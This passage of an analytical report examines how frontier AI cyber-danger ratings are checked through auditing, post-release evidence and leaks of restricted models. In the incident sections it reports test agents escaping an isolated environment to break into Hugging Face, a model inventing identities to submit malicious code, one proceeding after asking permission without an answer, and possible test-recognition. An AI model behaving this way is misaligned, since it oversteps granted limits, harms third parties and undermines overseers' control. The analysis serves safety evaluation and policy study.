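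Embedded evaluators could solve two of the problems AISI had with Astra, since they could start before the model was finished and ask staff how the tests worked. But they might also become too close to the people they check. Much depends on who appoints them and whether they can publish a disagreement.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the model as well as the company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes decisions. For a danger rating, they could check whether the advisory committee saw all the results and whether managers changed a threshold after the scores came in, neither of which a separate evaluator could discover with only a copy of the model.

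Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and a wider view of the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 in the near term for the leading developers. They concede that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

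These levels are separate from AL1 to AL3. An access level describes what the evaluator was allowed to do, while an assurance level describes how far others can rely on the conclusion. Even an evaluation with complete access to the weights would provide little assurance if the company could veto the report.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers constantly adjust models and filters. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Under that rule, AISI's finding on GPT-5.5's safeguards would have lapsed as soon as OpenAI changed the safeguards, and everyone would have known that no outsider had checked the new version. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, campaigns for auditing and so has an interest in the idea, but he and his colleagues are unusually frank about how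 little current audits could establish.

### Secrecy, cost and a shortage of evaluators

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator with an unfiltered model could misuse it or lose control of it, and the probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, using temporary accounts that log all their activity. The most sensitive documents could stay in a room at the developer's offices. Auditors could publish a short version of their findings and give the full one to the board or a regulator.

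AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, as it often does to find out what a model can do. OpenAI has also described an outside test in which a badly configured environment let its models reach the internet. Developers' own tests have failed in the same way, including the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so excluding outside evaluators wouldn't solve the problem. Running every test on the developer's machines might be more secure, but it would make evaluators dependent on the company they were checking.

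The other objection is that thorough evaluation takes time and people. Developers need staff to arrange secure access and answer questions, and a test lasting 20 business days could delay a release by a month. A check that began only when OpenAI rated Astra Critical would have delayed the model for weeks. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a single contact person at each company, which would shorten negotiations but not testing. An evaluator could also start testing earlier versions during training, then use the last few days to check what had changed.

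Skilled evaluators are harder to supply than contracts. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, letting organisations with different specialities work together, and creating a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. They warn that audits could become box-ticking exercises unless the number of auditors grows quickly without a fall in quality. While evaluators are scarce, it would be sensible for them to check the ratings that let a developer avoid safeguards, such as Astra's rating below Critical in biology, before the ratings that require safeguards.

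## What was seen after release

Once people use a model on real software, outsiders can check some of its developer's claims. Maintainers can confirm or reject the flaws it finds, and victims can report attacks. Success against real targets is better evidence of danger than a test score because nobody built those targets as an exercise. But this evidence arrives after the developer has decided who may use the model, and it covers only what people tried and chose to publish.

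### Flaws that Firefox's maintainers confirmed

In April 2026, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox in November, after Mozilla had searched the browser with several generations of AI models. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, says in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) that Firefox was already among the world's most hardened and scrutinised codebases when the year began. Mozilla had little reason to inflate either count, because every real flaw meant work for its staff, and more than 100 people contributed code to the April effort.

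The counts are good evidence that both models can find serious flaws, but weaker evidence about attacks. Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to check its grades. It grades a flaw as high if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger certain kinds of memory error, and it assumes that someone could exploit the error with enough effort. A real attacker usually has to chain several flaws together. When the models looked for ways out of the browser's sandbox, Mozilla let them assume that an attacker already controlled the code inside it. Mozilla also saw in its logs many attempts at one kind of escape that failed because it had already redesigned that part of the browser.

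The number of flaws found also depends on the search software as well as the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the 271 Firefox flaws found with Mythos are over ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits better search software as well as better models, and it built its own software only after Anthropic had sent it a first batch of flaws in February. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. That doesn't count against a high danger rating, because OpenAI's thresholds concern work that a model can automate, whether or not a person could also do it.

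The Linux results are closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical because GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits. The Indian Express (2026) reports that 588 of the model's 948 Linux exploits used previously unknown flaws. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the work cost $1.2 million. If that covers the whole effort, each exploit cost about $1,270, which many criminal groups could afford. However, OpenAI's own researchers ran the work, and it is unclear how many of the results maintainers have confirmed. The Vanguard USA relays a claim that the owners had patched everything, but ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings and that other fixes were still in progress.

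Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested the model in a mock power plant. Help Net Security quotes Dragos's chief AI officer as saying that the company told the model "almost nothing". The model still separated the industrial machines from the office ones and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective relays. This is relevant to the part of the Critical definition about working from only a general aim, though finding two flaws in a laboratory is far from attacking a defended plant.

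### How many Glasswing findings held up

Anthropic set up Glasswing to get software flaws repaired, but most of its findings are far from being repaired. In September 2026, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, compared Anthropic's claims with its public disclosure ledger. Garrity reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings after five months, and that about one in ten had reached the ledger.

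| Status of finding | Number | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet in the ledger | 23,417 | 89.5% |
| Reported to the maintainer, no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 8.0% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 0.9% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |
| In the ledger, apparently not yet reported | 191 | 0.7% |
| Duplicate | 2 | 0.01% |

Few findings have been fixed, mainly because there are too few people to check and fix them. Anthropic has outside security firms reproduce most findings before it reports them, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. OpenAI has the same problem. In its programme for open-source software, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every report by hand because, as OpenAI acknowledges, frontier models produce many false positives. The records are also inconsistent. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, more than twice as many as the ledger.

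Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. That comparison may be unfair, since rejecting a false report is quicker than repairing a real flaw. Withdrawn findings make up 9% of the ledger, about what Anthropic's claim implies. That share could still rise as maintainers work through the other reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, received five reports from Mythos, and only one was a real vulnerability.

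The severity ratings are a bigger problem. Where the ledger gives both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical and maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, so maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. Anthropic's own figures from May are only a little better. Reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, found that 1,587 were real, and confirmed 1,094 of those (69%) as high or critical. A developer that used the model's severity ratings as evidence of danger would overstate the number of serious flaws by about 60% on Anthropic's figures and 78% on the ledger's. But over a thousand confirmed serious flaws in open-source software still support Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was unusually capable.

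### Eight smaller models and one famous flaw

Critics of that view often cite an experiment in which all eight smaller models tested found one of the best-known flaws that Mythos Preview had found. If cheap models that anyone can download had the same abilities, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview would look unnecessary.

The flaw had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. The system copied data from a network message into a small area of memory without checking the data's length, so an attacker could overwrite the memory after it and take control of the machine. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found the flaw and built the exploit by itself. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave the eight models only the function that contained the flaw, and told them that it handled login data from the network and that the length came from the incoming message. All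 eight recognised the danger, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. At least one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is not an open-weight model.

The smaller models had a much easier task, because Mythos Preview had to find that function among thousands of files. The smaller models also raised many false alarms. After a reader's complaint, Fort ran six models three times each on the original function and on the repaired one. The models flagged the original in all 18 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. If one function in 100 had a serious flaw and the models wrongly flagged other sound functions at the same rate, only about 1.5% of their warnings would be correct.

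Recognising the flaw is also much easier than exploiting it. Fort told the smaller models which defences FreeBSD lacked, and they gave plausible accounts of how an attack might work. He then gave them a problem that Mythos Preview had faced. Its attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for about 304, so it had split the attack across 15 messages. None of the smaller models proposed splitting the attack, though several suggested other methods. Fort didn't test those methods, and the models had no tools for running code, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. He says the experiment doesn't show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

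Fort, in *System Over Model*, answered part of the objection by giving models the whole 1,653-line file and adding an automatic review of each finding. Three open-weight models were tested in both this experiment and the earlier one. With the whole file, they found the flaw in 6 of 9 runs, down from 9 of 9, but correctly cleared the repaired code in 8 of 9, up from 5. Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap OpenAI model, to scan about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort checked the top 30 to 40 with AI coding assistants and reported several, and a maintainer confirmed one as a bug. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

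Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding software flaws, so he has an interest in showing that the system matters more than the model. AISLE also claims credit for three FreeBSD security advisories in the same release cycle as three of Anthropic's. Even so, his results are good evidence that people could find real flaws without Mythos Preview. They don't show that restricting it was unnecessary, because much of the concern was about turning flaws into working attacks, and none of the smaller models did that.

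### How long a restriction keeps its value

A restriction can also start out justified and lose its value as other models catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, open-weight models would match it on such tasks between early August and early November. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

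The lag gives defenders a head start, which is useful only if they fix flaws in time. Companies that scan their own code can fix them quickly, as Mozilla did. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are slower, and after five months the ledger listed only 202 fixes. A severe flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, and then users still have to install the update. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people are already finding some of the same flaws.

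AISI's estimate is based on how two models performed on tests, so the gap could be longer for attacks on well-defended networks. Attackers also need expensive hardware to run the largest open-weight models. But a danger threshold stays fixed while open-weight models improve. Once one of them reaches High in hacking, restricting every other model at that level mostly inconveniences defenders. Restricting a newer model well beyond High would still be worthwhile, so a developer has to keep reconsidering which abilities it restricts.

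### An espionage campaign with a model on general sale

The best-known possible case of a missed danger came before Mythos Preview. In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in a major AI-led spying operation, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats* (2025). The tool ran on a model that anyone could buy access to, so the attackers did not have to steal a password or pass any vetting.

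Anthropic did not rate its model on OpenAI's scale, so the campaign is not evidence of a wrong rating on that scale, even though an AI-led operation sounds much like the automated operations in OpenAI's definition of High. A state-sponsored group also has its own skilled hackers, so measuring what the model added would require knowing what the group could have done without it. Uplift trials make that comparison, but investigators of a real attack can't.

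The campaign is stronger evidence against the access decision. A spying group got useful work out of a product on general sale, so its safeguards were too weak, whatever rating the model deserved. Anthropic could find this out because the group was using its service. If the group had downloaded an open-weight model, no developer could have seen what it did.

### Attacks that began inside tests

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no malicious customer. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in which OpenAI had instructed them to pursue advanced exploitation. To measure their full capabilities, OpenAI ran the test without the filters it applies to customers' requests. The agents' environment was isolated except for a route for installing software packages, and they escaped by chaining together several flaws.

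The Vanguard USA, citing the security news site CyberScoop, identifies the agents as GPT-5.6 models. Before the attack, OpenAI had explained why GPT-5.6 Sol was not Critical. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found flaws and the building blocks of exploits, but had not produced a complete exploit by itself. OpenAI also judged Sol better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish.

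The July attack makes that judgement less convincing but doesn't refute it. One successful attack doesn't show that a model is reliable, and Hugging Face's systems may not count as well defended under OpenAI's definition. In August, OpenAI still listed Sol's rating as High. If that rating missed a danger, the mistake mattered inside the company as well as outside, because a Critical rating would have triggered OpenAI's rule on halting development.

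Mythos 5 caused a similar incident in the same month, during an evaluation by AISI. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Anthropic called this behaviour severe. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra also invented identities to attack software maintainers in simulations, and sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without an answer.

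In both July incidents, the harm came from the most trusted tier, the developer's own staff and government testers, who have fuller access than any customer. Checking their identities would have made no difference, because none of them meant to attack anyone. The models did things nobody had asked for, and danger ratings don't measure that tendency. A rating still helps testers judge how strong a test environment has to be, but if it understates the model's ability, an environment built to match it may be too weak.

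OpenAI has since tried to change the tendency itself. GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the July attack, according to The Vanguard USA. ETV Bharat reports that in a test with a tempting target outside the model's permitted scope, GPT-5.6-Cyber left the target alone in 94.49% of trials without special instructions, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 99.93%. In 10,000 trials, that would be about 550 violations for the older model and 7 for the newer one. Even 7 could be too many, because a single violation can affect a real company. Since GPT-6 Cyber trained on a similar simulation, it may also have learned to recognise this kind of test, in which case it would be less restrained in real use.

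### What restriction costs defenders

Restricting a dual-use ability hinders defenders even when the danger rating is right. The reported 55% drop in blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 gives a rough idea of how much. If people used the two models in similar ways, and if Anthropic is right that the newer safeguards are equally robust, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked either assumption, and the number of blocks doesn't show how many flaws went unrepaired because of them.

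Another figure from Anthropic better indicates what defenders lose without access to Mythos. A security firm told the company that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found, Help Net Security reports. Defenders without Mythos might miss some flaws that an attacker with a comparable model would find. However, the firm is anonymous and Anthropic chose to publicise its result, so the fraction could easily be different elsewhere.

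Approval doesn't always get defenders the help they need. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI made for vetted security professionals, completed only 57.3% of requests in one evaluation (The Hacker News, 2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber did far better, but it is available only in Daybreak Red, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. About 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument when a US government order took Fable 5 off the market in June. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports their claim that the ban disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, filled the gap.

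These complaints are most persuasive about finding flaws, because Fort's experiments suggest that cheap models can already do this to some extent. A filter that stops a defender from searching her own code does little to protect her if an attacker can search it with a free model. The complaints are weaker about building exploits, where restricted models seem to have a larger lead. Defenders sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, but they can repair many flaws without one. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Most of these customers were companies repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to accept the fix.

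### When nobody reports misuse

A few months without a severe attack are weak evidence that a model is less dangerous than its rating, because such attacks are rare. Suppose a model led to one severe attack every two years on average, at random times. The chance of no attack in the first six months would be e^(−0.25), or about 78%. If investigators could trace only half of such attacks to the model, the chance that they traced none to it in that time would be about 88%. GPT-6 Cyber launched on 5 November 2026, so it has been observed for less than six months.

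Tracing an attack to a model is hard because an exploit looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Even flaws found by honest users take time to become public, because researchers usually wait up to 90 days before publishing them.

What is observed after release also depends on who has access. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it has vetted, so a year without misuse might show that it chose them well, but would be weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the model. A year without misuse of a model on general sale would be more informative, because many more people would have had the chance to misuse it, though its request filters might have blocked their attempts.

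## Leaks of restricted models and other dual-use software

A developer can vet every customer and still lose control of who uses its model. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Only the organisations in Project Glasswing were supposed to have it. The reported facts are much better evidence that the company's security was poor, as some commentators concluded, than that the model could not be very dangerous, as others concluded.

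### The Mythos Preview case

Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is strong evidence that someone outside Glasswing could use the model that day, but weaker evidence of when the access began, how many people shared it, or what they had done with it. Most other outlets repeated Bloomberg's report, so the number of articles adds little further evidence. For example, NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Accessed By Unauthorised Users* is a syndicated summary of it.

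Anthropic told Agence France-Presse that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The company did not say whether the report was true. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the company said there was no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Unnamed sources told Techopedia that the activity took place on an outside development platform, not in Anthropic's production service. These assurances date from the first days of the investigation, when Anthropic may not have looked everywhere.

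The accounts differ on how the group got in. According to SiliconANGLE and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* emphasizes an educated guess about the model's location, and says the contractor's employee seems to have helped at least in part. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the employee got in first and then gave colleagues access. Anthropic's vetting failed if an approved worker shared access, and a technical check was missing if a good guess was nearly enough, though both failures may have happened.

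Accounts also differ on the date of the access. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, says it happened in February, on the day of the model's debut. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and the rest of her account fits April, so February is probably a mistake.

The group reportedly avoided hacking and gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. SiliconANGLE and Tom's Hardware say the group did this to avoid detection, while The Next Web reports that the members described themselves as curious. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody else appears to have confirmed this.

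On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the group still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, so the public doesn't know when the access ended or whether anyone with worse intentions used the same route.

Anthropic had already leaked information about Mythos a few weeks earlier. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, in a data store that anyone could search. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error in configuring its publishing system, and closed the store to the public after Fortune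 alerted it.

The reported files did not include the model itself, so they gave nobody access to its abilities. But people who hunt for unreleased models learned about this one 12 days before the launch. The draft makes claims similar to Anthropic's later public ones, but it is only weak evidence that Anthropic believed them, because Anthropic wrote it as a public announcement rather than a private assessment.

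### Five older leaks

Companies and governments have lost control of dangerous or restricted software many times. EternalBlue, a secret exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built for a flaw in Windows, is the best example of a leaked tool that proved as dangerous as its owner believed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. The WannaCry attack used it to spread that May, and NotPetya did the same in June. A White House estimate put the damage from NotPetya alone at about $10 billion.

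In July 2015, an intruder stole and published about 400 gigabytes of internal files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. Within days, criminals were using one of the company's exploits for Adobe Flash. After a leak like this, the owner may have very little time to warn people.

Cobalt Strike is a legitimate tool for testing a network's defences. Its maker, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals have used cracked copies for years, including in ransomware attacks. Fortra, Microsoft and the police have used court orders and takedowns against the servers that run these copies. In 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Owners can therefore make leaked software harder to use, but progress is slow and some copies stay in use.

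In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Checking applicants does little to restrict access if anyone who receives the weights can pass on a copy.

For a developer that has heard of no leaks, the most worrying precedent is the theft at Trenchant. This unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025, a former senior manager pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of its exploits and selling them to a Russian broker, which the US Justice Department says he did over three years. He had passed the checks and held a position of trust, and the buyer had good reason to keep the sales secret.

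### What a developer can take back

All five cases involved files that people could copy and keep. No report suggests that the group using Mythos Preview obtained the model's weights. The group could use the model only while someone hosted it, so Anthropic could cut them off once it knew how they were getting in. Hosted access can end quickly, as it did when Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

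But a developer can revoke access only after it learns of a leak. The people using Mythos Preview without authorization reportedly had access for at least two weeks, and Anthropic's reference to "a report" may mean that it learned of them from journalists. Revoking access also doesn't take back anything an intruder has already obtained, such as a working exploit.

Distillation, which trains a new model on a restricted model's answers, falls between hosted access and a stolen copy of the weights. The developer can stop supplying answers, but it can't recover the ones it has already given or remove what another model learned from them. The copy is usually incomplete, because the new model learns mainly about the subjects its makers asked about. They also need their own base model and computing power to train it.

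The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed public accusation in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

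GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were both on general sale, so the accusation is evidence that companies distil public models on a large scale, but not that anyone has distilled Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber. The agencies also describe the practice as a threat to American technological leadership, so they have reasons to oppose it that are unrelated to dangerous abilities. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian news report, says Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, doesn't see distillation as a serious commercial threat and worries more that another model could acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

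Restricting access makes distillation harder because fewer accounts can be used to collect the model's answers. One account receiving 100 tokens a second without a break would collect about 121 million in two weeks. A distiller who wanted a billion in that time would need more than eight such accounts, and a developer is more likely to notice them among a few thousand vetted users than among millions of customers. A few hobbyists building websites would not collect anywhere near this much, but a company with the same access could have tried to.

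The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a whole company. They also suggest moving suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. Defenders suspected by mistake might then take the weaker model's failure to find flaws as a sign that their code was safe. Developers already act against distillers. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post of 30 September 2026 on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

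### Does a leak discredit the rating?

John Gruber argued in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) that the leak of Mythos reflects badly on Anthropic either way. If the model is as dangerous as Anthropic claims, he wrote, the leak is a colossal failure, and if the leak is no big deal, Anthropic has misled people about the danger. This is a fair criticism of the company, but it doesn't show that the danger rating was wrong. The leak is a colossal failure only if the model is dangerous. Even if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said, the leak could have done little damage because of who the intruders were.

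Other coverage mixed questions about access and capability more freely. In its headline for *Outsiders are already accessing Anthropic’s new AI model* (2026), Cyber Daily also asked whether Mythos is "really that powerful". Anyone who argues that the rating was worthless because the model leaked has to defend four claims: that outsiders used the model, that a developer would not let this happen to a model it thought was dangerous, that the intruders' harmless use shows the model is harmless, and that a rating has no value if the developer doesn't believe it.

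Outsiders probably did use the model. Bloomberg saw a demonstration, and Anthropic took the report seriously enough to investigate.

The leak doesn't show that Anthropic thought Mythos was safe. The NSA had strong reasons to protect EternalBlue and still lost control of it. Gruber himself points out that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, weeks earlier. Anthropic had obvious commercial reasons to keep that code private, so carelessness explains both leaks better than a secret belief that Mythos was harmless. The reported weak point was also in a contractor's environment, where Anthropic's staff may have had less control.

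Still, a leak could be slight evidence that a rating is too high if developers that exaggerate danger also take less care. Suppose, using invented percentages, that before the leak someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the rating is right and a 20% chance that it is too high. If correctly rated and overrated models leak equally often, the leak doesn't change this estimate. If 30% of correctly rated models leak and 45% of overrated ones do, the chance that the rating is right falls to 73%. But a dangerous model may also attract more intruders. If 40% of correctly rated models leak and 30% of overrated ones do, the chance rises to 84%. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but a good test of the model could change the estimate much more than either.

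The intruders' harmless use is even weaker evidence. They reportedly asked for websites, which can't show whether the model could break into a bank. Ten failed hacking attempts would at least have put an upper limit on the model's success rate with the methods tried, but without any attempts, the rate could be anything. If they avoided hacking because they feared Anthropic would notice, their restraint was partly a result of monitoring. A criminal might have risked losing the same access for one valuable attack.

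A developer can exaggerate a model's danger for publicity and still have a dangerous product. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, called its promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The way to check the rating is to look at evidence of the model's ability, such as AISI's simulated attacks and the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed.

*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to an American official. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that, according to the head of the NSA, the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. If that is accurate, it is far stronger evidence that the model is dangerous than the leak is that it is safe. But Warner was repeating someone else's statement,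 he mentioned it only briefly, and the NSA declined to comment. The claim is also hard to assess without knowing what access and help the testers gave the model.

The best argument against Anthropic's restrictions came from the cybersecurity leaders who asked the government to lift its June directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly use other models for the same work, so they are able to make the comparison. If they are right, restricting Mythos prevents less harm than Anthropic claims, whether or not the model leaks. Mythos could still be dangerous, though, since several models could reach the same threshold.

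### What a leak does show

A leak is direct evidence of whether a developer's security matches its rating. A company that considers a model too dangerous to sell should give contractors access only under protections suited to that danger. The access was reportedly easy to get, which suggests that Anthropic did not do this in at least one vendor's environment. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that controlled release had "failed at its weakest link before the model's capabilities were ever the issue". He sells security products, but the reported facts support him. OpenAI later limited the network addresses that could be used to access GPT-6 Cyber. Controls like this can make borrowed credentials less useful, although an insider at an approved address could still get around them.

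Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the three incidents the company disclosed in July, in which its models reached real computer systems because a third-party evaluation environment was misconfigured. It attributes these incidents, and Mythos 5's attack during AISI's test, partly to "a failure of operational security". The same fix would not have prevented both the April incident, in which people gained access to a model, and the later ones, in which models reached the internet. But Anthropic depended on an outside organisation's set-up in both cases, and a developer that checks only its own systems would miss such weaknesses.

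It is less clear whether announcing a high rating attracts intruders. Tim Mackey of Black Duck, a software security company, compared Anthropic's message about Mythos to a challenge in a hacking competition, where success would include claiming to have got in. The group reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement, which fits his comparison. But its members already collected information about unreleased models and reportedly accessed others that Anthropic had not advertised as dangerous, so they may have wanted Mythos because it was new. The March leak had also revealed the model and Anthropic's concerns about it, so the April announcement may have added little temptation.

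Keeping ratings secret would be a poor solution, because defenders need to know that attackers may soon have better tools, and outsiders can't question a rating they haven't seen. A developer can publish the rating without revealing which contractors have the model, and can test those contractors' security before the announcement.

The April leak also shows that a high rating brings only partial protection. The Next Web judged that the unauthorised access undermined the logic of Glasswing "without entirely defeating it". A few people with unauthorised access are a much smaller danger than general release, which would let any criminal who could pay try the model. The restriction could still keep most attackers out, although Anthropic could no longer assume that it kept out all of them.

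David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, drew a stronger conclusion, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if an online forum got in, China must already have done so. Chinese intelligence agencies have more resources than hobbyists, and the Trenchant case shows that a buyer can benefit from a leak for years without the public finding out. But the hobbyists reportedly had a member who worked for the right contractor, and a spy agency might not have had such a contact. The leak makes secret access by a government more plausible, but it isn't evidence that it happened.

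### How more users make a leak more likely

Lindner also thought that a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies. Suppose 2,000 people can use a model and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. To keep it below 10%, each person's chance would have to be below about 1 in 19,000.

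The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often an approved user leaks a model. If an announcement attracted more intruders and doubled each person's chance of a leak to 0.2%, the chance of at least one leak would rise to 98%. If 20 careless people each had a 5% chance and the other 1,980 shared the remaining risk equally, the total would hardly change, at about 87%. Removing those 20 people, 1% of the group, would reduce it to 63%. A developer that can find its riskiest users, perhaps at contractors with weak security, can therefore make a leak much less likely without turning away many defenders.

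If everyone uses the same platform, a single fault may expose all the accounts at once. For the same average risk per person, shared faults cause rarer but larger leaks than independent faults do, and removing individual users does little to prevent these leaks.

The harm from each leak depends on whether the developer can revoke access and how quickly. In the example, there would be two leaks a year on average. If the developer took two weeks to discover and close each one, outsiders would have access about 7% of the time. If it took six months, they would have access about 63% of the time. If the weights leaked, the developer could not revoke access, so a single leak would give outsiders access permanently.

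But even a permanent leak removes only the protection that the restriction would still have provided. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, close to AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking. If competitors would match a restricted model after six and a half months anyway, a permanent leak after three months deprives defenders of the remaining three and a half months of protection.

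This makes it possible to compare groups of different sizes. If r leaks are expected per year and competitors are T years behind, outsiders get the ability after an average of (1 − e^(−rT))/r years, either through a leak or because competitors catch up. The table uses the same 0.1% yearly chance of a leak per person and counts every leak as permanent.

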